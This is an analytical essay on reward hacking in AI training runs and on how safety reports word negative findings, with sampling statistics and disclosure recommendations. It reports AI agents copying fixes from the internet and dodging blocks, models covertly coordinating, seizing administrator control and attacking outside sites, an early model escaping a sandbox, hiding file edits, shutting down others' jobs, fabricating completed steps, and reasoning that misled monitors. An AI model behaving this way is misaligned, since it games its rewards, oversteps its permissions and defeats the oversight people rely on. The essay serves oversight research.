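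The overall rate of reward hacking can be low even when the rate on one set of tasks is high. In one audit, 24 of 66 sessions (36 percent) on OpenSWE, a set of software repair tasks, fetched the original project or its fix from GitHub. But in a round of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions, 24 sessions are only 0.02 to 0.24 percent of the total, similar to the rates in the Mythos Preview review. If the round had 100,000 sessions, a random sample of 3,000 would include none of the 24 about 48 percent of the time.

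Those 24 sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the other 42, so they collected about 87 percent of the group's reward. In SWE-rebench V2, another set of repair tasks, sessions that fetched material from the internet earned 11 of the 19 perfect scores. A developer should therefore report the share of reward that came from hacks as well as the share of episodes that contained them.

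### Repairs that move the hack elsewhere

After the developers removed the later fix from the version history, the agents in the OpenSWE sessions turned to GitHub instead. Some tasks need the internet to install software, so the developers could not always cut off access and built rules that allow or block particular sites and pages. They concluded that a lasting repair has to remove the underlying weakness, for instance by generating new test programs each time instead of trying to recognise stored answers.

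Rogero recounts that Alibaba's Qwen Team saw similar behaviour in its work on the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next. When the team blocked certain GitHub actions, the agents tried other commands to get around the block. The team also plotted the model's benchmark scores during training with and without a blocker for reward hacking. Rogero treats the comparison as some evidence that training strengthens a successful hack. The evidence is indirect, because benchmark scores do not measure how many training episodes contained hacks. In a later paper, the team found that monitoring and penalising specific patterns of hacking reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

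A review after a repair therefore has to look for new ways to cheat as well as the old one. If the Avalon-M1 developers had searched only for sessions that read the version history, OpenSWE would have appeared free of reward hacking even though a third of its sessions were copying the answer from the internet.

### Two months of exploitation at OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that hacking had continued during training without its knowledge. According to Rogero's summary of the account OpenAI gave in August at Black Hat, a security conference, OpenAI's models spent more than two months exploiting an internal system for managing software. They first used it to pass messages and coordinate, and later gained administrator control. OpenAI learned of this only when the activity crashed the system in early July.

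OpenAI then took away the models' administrator access, patched the vulnerabilities they had used and continued training. Within days, the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. Shortly afterwards, they broke out onto the internet and began coordinated attacks on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks. Rogero argues that OpenAI reinforced the models' search for more exploits by training them while their exploits were succeeding.

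If OpenAI had said in June that it knew of no such exploitation, the statement would have been sincere but wrong. A developer's silence about reward hacking is weak evidence that none occurred unless readers know what the developer checked.

Bad luck in sampling is an unlikely explanation unless the behaviour was very rare. Suppose reviewers had read 1,000 random transcripts a week for nine weeks. If the exploit appeared in one episode in 1,000, the chance of never drawing one would have been about 0.01 percent. At one in 10,000, it would have been 41 percent. The other possibilities are that nobody reviewed the relevant transcripts, or that a person or detector saw the exploit and did not recognise it. It is unclear from Rogero's account which of these happened.

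A message that one agent left for another in a software system could have been hard to recognise, because it can look like ordinary work in a single transcript and its purpose may become clear only when another agent acts on it. Reviewers would then need to compare transcripts with one another and with the system's logs. If the messages passed between episodes, they would also break the assumption of independent episodes in an unusually direct way, since one agent's discovery could raise the hack rate in many other episodes.

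OpenAI had previously found more obvious hacks in training. Rogero reproduces excerpts from a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which models wrote out plans to cheat, in one case ending with "Let's hack." A detector that catches such statements may be unable to catch a harmless-looking message.

Reviewers cannot detect some reward problems from any single transcript. In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. According to Rogero, OpenAI traced this to a reward model, an AI grader, that it had built to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures, and OpenAI used some of the resulting answers to train new models. One mention of a goblin would not trouble a reviewer. To see that the habit was spreading, someone would have to think of counting such mentions across many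 transcripts.

### Whether any of these runs was clean

All the runs described above contained reward hacking, but this does not show that every large run does. Six of the models come from Anthropic, and their training may have shared environments and methods, so they are not six independent cases. The developers also put very different amounts of effort into their searches, which makes it hard to tell whether one run had less hacking than another or only a less thorough review.

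If reviewers drew 300,000 transcripts at random, roughly the scale of the Mythos Preview review, and flagged none, that would be strong evidence that the hacks their detector can recognise are rare. The upper bound on the rate of such hacks would be 0.001 percent, one-tenth of the rate at which Mythos Preview bypassed its network restrictions. The review would support a claim about reward hacking in general only if it also counted common hacks such as deleted tests and hard-coded answers.

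## How safety reports word negative findings

Outsiders rarely see the transcripts from a training run. Instead, they read about them in a risk report or a system card, a developer's published account of how it tested a model. Small differences in wording can change the meaning of these reports. "No reward hacking occurred" is a claim about the whole run, but "We did not observe reward hacking" covers only what the reviewers saw, so it would be true even if they had read only ten transcripts.

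### Five forms of negative finding

| Wording | What the author asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "Did not occur" | No case exists in the stated population | A single case |
| "We did not observe" | The reviewers saw no case in what they examined | Proof that they saw one |
| "No evidence of" | Nothing they found pointed to it, in their judgement | A finding that plainly does |
| "Less than 0.01%" | The rate is below a stated figure | A higher count over the same denominator |
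| "Very low risk" | The author thinks serious harm is unlikely | Almost nothing, unless the author gives a number |

A flat denial that a behaviour occurred is justified only if the search for it was complete and reliable. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests, through an internet connection that should not have been there. Anthropic wrote that Claude did not copy itself out or "deliberately attempt to escape its test environment" in any of these incidents. The incidents involved only six test runs, so people could read all of them and say with confidence what the model did. The word "deliberately" is harder to support because it depends on what the model believed about its surroundings. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong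 claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on Claude's own statements.

The wording "we did not observe" is easier to defend, but its qualifiers can exclude much of the relevant behavior. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts from Mythos Preview and reported that it had not observed "any clear instances of deceptive or highly surprising actions" that were not roughly aimed at solving the task. The last condition excludes nearly all reward hacking, since a hack is usually an attempt to score well on the task. The same review found the network bypasses. Some academic papers that use this wording, such as *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, also state the limits of their evidence.

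The phrase "no evidence of" doesn't show how thorough the search was, and it can easily turn into a stronger claim. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic claimed that its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 "found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims pursued consistently across situations. A section heading in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* begins "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals". Headings have to be short, but without "evidence of", this one becomes a claim that the model has no such goals.

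OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) has a more careful example. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might block its release. The model scored between 99.6 and 100 percent, which OpenAI describes as "little behavioral evidence of strategic underperformance". The qualifier "behavioral" is needed because Apollo also read the model's reasoning and, in 52 percent of samples, found signs that the model suspected an alignment test. OpenAI reports both results but not the number of samples.

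A rate such as "less than 0.01%" is more useful because it can be wrong. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a figure of this kind for the Gemini models, an upper confidence limit of 1 in 2,700. Such a figure can also be an observed rate that someone has rounded up. A single case in 20,000 is an observed rate of 0.005%, which is "less than 0.01%", but the 95% upper bound is 0.024%.

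A rating of "very low risk" combines judgements about how often a model misbehaves, how much harm would follow and whether safeguards would stop it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from Anthropic's models "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August the rating for misalignment had risen to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Readers can tell from these ratings which way Anthropic's view moved, but not whether the estimated risk rose by a tenth or a hundredfold.

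### The 24-hour check of Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let staff work with a new model once the tests run during training looked acceptable. For Mythos Preview, whose abilities had grown sharply, it added a 24-hour check before staff could use the model in tools such as Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic describes running about a dozen assessments in parallel. An AI investigator probed the model in simulated scenarios. The team replayed a week of real coding prompts from inside the company and reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make it up.

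The check "found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals", and the team recommended going ahead. The check did find lesser problems. The model sometimes fabricated steps it had not completed, and it knowingly submitted incorrect proofs in difficult mathematics.

Staff began using the model on February 24, and more serious incidents followed. In one test, a simulated user asked an early version to break out of a secured computer and notify a researcher. It did so, then posted details of its exploit on public websites without being asked. In another case, an early version found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, and made sure the edits would not appear in the project's change history. An early version that was asked to end one evaluation job shut down similar jobs belonging to every user.

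Anthropic later acknowledged that the 24-hour check had caught none of the most concerning behaviours. It gave several reasons besides the number of transcripts needed to find rare behaviours. The AI investigator struggled to imitate very long working sessions, the situations that worried Anthropic most. Only a small group could use the model during the check, so it was used for fewer kinds of work than it would be later. Anthropic also focused on the most blatant failures because the deadline was short.

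These incidents did not refute the original finding. Anthropic still believes that the early versions were trying to finish their tasks by reckless means and had no hidden goal. The finding was accurate but narrow, and the incidents involved behaviour it did not cover. Similarly, a developer could accurately report "no evidence of tampering with the grader" about a run full of hard-coded answers.

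Anthropic does not give the number of transcripts in the check, so readers cannot calculate how rare a behavior it could have detected. Anthropic's later monitoring of internal use found attempts to get around restrictions in no more than 0.01 percent of completions. Even at that rate, a replay of 5,000 completions would have a 61 percent chance of including none. A larger replay would have reduced that chance but would not have lengthened the simulated sessions. Anthropic plans to repeat the check for future models and to run more tests inside the software its agents actually use.

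### Missing counts and confused units

Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures by AI developers and found only one result that included exact counts of both harmful outcomes and cases. Readers therefore could not calculate an upper bound for most of the results, even with the simplest formula. None of the nine disclosures reported how similar the cases were to one another.

Exact counts can still mislead if the unit is unclear. In the Claude 2 example, where 4 of 328 prompts drew a harmful response, Kaur calculates a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the rate per prompt. The rate per response is uncertain because each prompt received five responses and Anthropic did not publish the total number that were harmful. That total could be anywhere from 4 to 20 out of 1,640, or 0.24 to 1.2 percent, and sampling error would widen the range.

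Anthropic gives two upper limits for how often early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and tried to hide it: less than 0.001 percent of "interactions", and less than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. The second limit is a tenth of the first. Both can be correct, because an interaction may not be the same as a transcript and the figures may cover different uses of the model. Without the counts, readers cannot tell which to rely on.

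Missing denominators also make it hard to judge an improvement. Early versions of Mythos Preview behaved in clearly dishonest ways in less than 0.0002 percent of completions, and Anthropic saw no clear case from the final version. If both had a rate of one in 500,000, a sample of 100,000 completions from the final version would still have an 82 percent chance of containing no cases. Showing that the final version's rate is below one in 500,000 would take about 1.5 million clean completions, and more if the monitor misses some cases. Anthropic may well have had that many, but it doesn't report the number.

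Kaur proposes publishing the strongest claim the test supports instead of the bare observation. Without collecting new data, a developer that runs 520 prompts and sees no harmful outputs can say that the rate of harmful outputs is below one in 174 at 95 percent confidence.

### Two published statements as bounded claims

Anthropic wrote of the Mythos Preview training review: "We did not observe any sign of unexpected coherent goals." A bounded version might read:

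> In a random sample of 300,000 training episodes, our review found no sign of unexpected coherent goals. We estimate that the review catches half of the episodes that contain such a sign. At 95 percent confidence, fewer than one in 50,000 episodes contained such a sign.

Two of these numbers are assumptions. Anthropic gives the sample size only as "several hundred thousand", and nobody has published the review's sensitivity to signs of this kind. Anthropic knows the sample size and could estimate the sensitivity with planted transcripts. It also sampled from "much of" the training process, so the bound would cover only that part. Even with better numbers, the bound would apply only to episodes that show a sign of a hidden goal. A model could have such a goal and never show it in training, and reviewing more transcripts would not bound the chance of that.

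The other statement comes from the investigation of the cybersecurity incidents. In July, Anthropic reported reviewing 141,006 test runs and identifying three incidents. US Representative Casar's office wrote to ask Anthropic which models and dates those runs covered, and whether it could now affirm that there had been no other incidents.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set with internet access that its earlier search had missed. The set included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

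The rule of three would turn this into a rate below one in 160 million, or at most three further incidents. That is the wrong calculation, because the search covered every transcript in the collection and the only uncertainty is what it missed. The four known incidents can serve as planted cases. Catching four out of four supports a sensitivity of at least 40 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence. At that sensitivity, the search would miss seven further incidents 2.9 percent of the time and eight only 1.7 percent of the time. Anthropic could therefore have written:

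> Our search of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents and no others as severe. If it finds unknown incidents as reliably as known ones, at most seven remain undetected, with 95 percent confidence.

The condition in the second sentence favors Anthropic, because all four known incidents came from tests built by the same partner and Anthropic had studied them before it ran the search. The first scan would also have missed any incident that left no obvious trace of internet access. Still, "at most seven if that condition holds" is a better answer to Casar's question than a flat denial or silence.

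### Objections from outside reviewers

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. It usually agrees with their conclusions but finds the evidence weaker than Anthropic suggests. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". However, it was uncertain about one of the four supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

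METR's main objection was that the assessment might not be sensitive enough. It expected the model to recognise many of the artificial scenarios as tests. It also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught, which suggested there might be more. For instance, Opus 4.6 had cheated in over 10 percent of runs on one of METR's sets of long software tasks. METR also complained that Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its conclusion. Without such a threshold, almost any result can be described as "no evidence".

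The wording of a negative finding can leave out ambiguous answers, as it did in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic reported that 0 of 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of the 16 had at first given answers suggesting that this was possible or likely. Anthropic followed up with those five and then counted all of them as negative. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that one of the five never directly answered the question. It says a more accurate summary would be that one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up.

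The survey's lowest answer was "<50% chance". Someone who put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%". It found the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish" the conclusion, but accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported such automation after months of public use.

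METR wrote in March that it would have been less confident in its verdict on sabotage if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but it is available only after release and depends on someone noticing incidents. When METR wrote this, the January break-in by an early version of the same model had already happened, but Anthropic did not discover it until August.

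METR saw unpublished material under a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either review. METR says it wants to move away from such vetoes. It has also tried assessing risks directly instead of checking one company's argument. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally.

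Statements in any system card are weak evidence, however carefully worded, if a developer with a bad model would have published the same statements. This can happen when a developer tests a model, fixes what it finds and repeats until the results look good, because the released model will then pass whether the fixes were deep or superficial.

### Whether several lines of evidence fail together

Anthropic's reply to doubts about any single test is that its conclusion does not depend on one. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it drew on several sources of evidence, "often independent". Its judgement of the model's alignment combined five:

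- audits in simulated scenarios
- use of the model inside the company
- monitoring of training, with checks of the environments
- experience with earlier models
- tests of whether the model could act covertly.

The argument is strong if the sources fail for different reasons. Suppose each of five sources has a 20 percent chance of missing a bad model and always passes an acceptable one. If the misses are independent, all five will miss a bad model only 0.03 percent of the time, and five clean results divide the odds that the model is bad by 3,125. If instead half of each source's misses come from a cause that makes all five miss, the chance that all five miss a bad model is about 10 percent, and the same results divide the odds by only about ten.

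These checks share some causes of failure because Claude models summarised the training transcripts, played the investigator in the audits and judged the results. Anthropic ran the audits twice, once with Opus 4.6 in those roles and once with Mythos Preview, and found the same overall trends when it compared models. This agreement makes a quirk of one judge less likely to matter, but both judges were Claude models and could have the same blind spots. METR recommends using several different language models for important reviews and having people check their verdicts.

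Another shared weakness is reliance on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors on the cybersecurity incidents and found that monitors that read the reasoning would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitors to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Similar reasoning could mislead both a training monitor and an audit judge.

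Experience with earlier models is at most partly independent evidence. Their record looks good in part because similar tests and monitors found little wrong with them. Anthropic gives this experience less weight for Mythos Preview because the model is so much more capable than its predecessors.

Use inside the company revealed the reckless behaviour that the audits and the 24-hour check had missed, so it did not share their failure. The argument from several lines of evidence therefore has some force, though the five sources probably amount to two or three independent ones. Internal use is the most independent of them, but it requires the model to be already working on real systems.

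The argument is weaker still for a claim about reward hacking in a training run. Four of the five sources concern how the model behaves outside training. Only the monitoring of training and the environment checks provide evidence about the run itself, and they are not independent, because both can miss an exploit that nobody thought of. Anthropic says the environment checks found numerous problems before training, including potential reward hacks. It knows the checks missed some problems but has not measured how many.

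### What a report should disclose

Readers of a report that found no reward hacking need enough information to recalculate the bound and to see what could make it wrong. The table lists the minimum information and compares it with the template Kaur proposes for tests that found no harm, and with the details OpenAI says standards for outside evaluations should require.

| What to disclose | Kaur's template | OpenAI's list |
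|---|---|---|
| What counted as a hack | Yes | Partly |
| Which episodes or tasks the claim covers, and how the reviewers chose their sample | Partly | Partly |
| What counted as one case | Yes | No |
| Number of cases and number of hacks | Yes | No |
| How strongly cases resemble one another | Yes | No |
| Upper bound and confidence level | Yes | No |
| Share of known hacks or known bad models that the test caught | Yes | No |
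| Model version, tools and computing budget | Partly | Yes |
| Earlier tests, and fixes made between them | No | No |

OpenAI wrote its list mainly for tests of what a model can do and of how well safeguards resist attack. In a footnote, it says the guidance is not meant to settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment or a model's propensities, which would include its tendency to hack. The missing statistics are still a serious gap, because a safeguard test that finds no successful attack needs to be reported with its sample size as much as a test for hacking does.

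The guidance is stronger on test conditions that statisticians tend to overlook. It recommends that evaluators describe the software around the model and the number of attempts allowed, since both can change the result. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59 percent. A model that never hacks in 20 steps might hack in 200, so a report of no hacking should state the step limit.

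OpenAI also asks evaluators to look for reward hacking in every assessment and to explain how confirmed cases changed the score. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, the model at first appeared able to complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers disqualified the successes that came from reward hacking. But evaluators can describe how they looked for hacks without estimating what share their method would have caught.

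Neither list covers tests run before the published one, so a developer could satisfy both without mentioning earlier failures. Kaur separately recommends that developers register their sampling plan and decision rule before testing, which would let readers compare the published test with the planned one.
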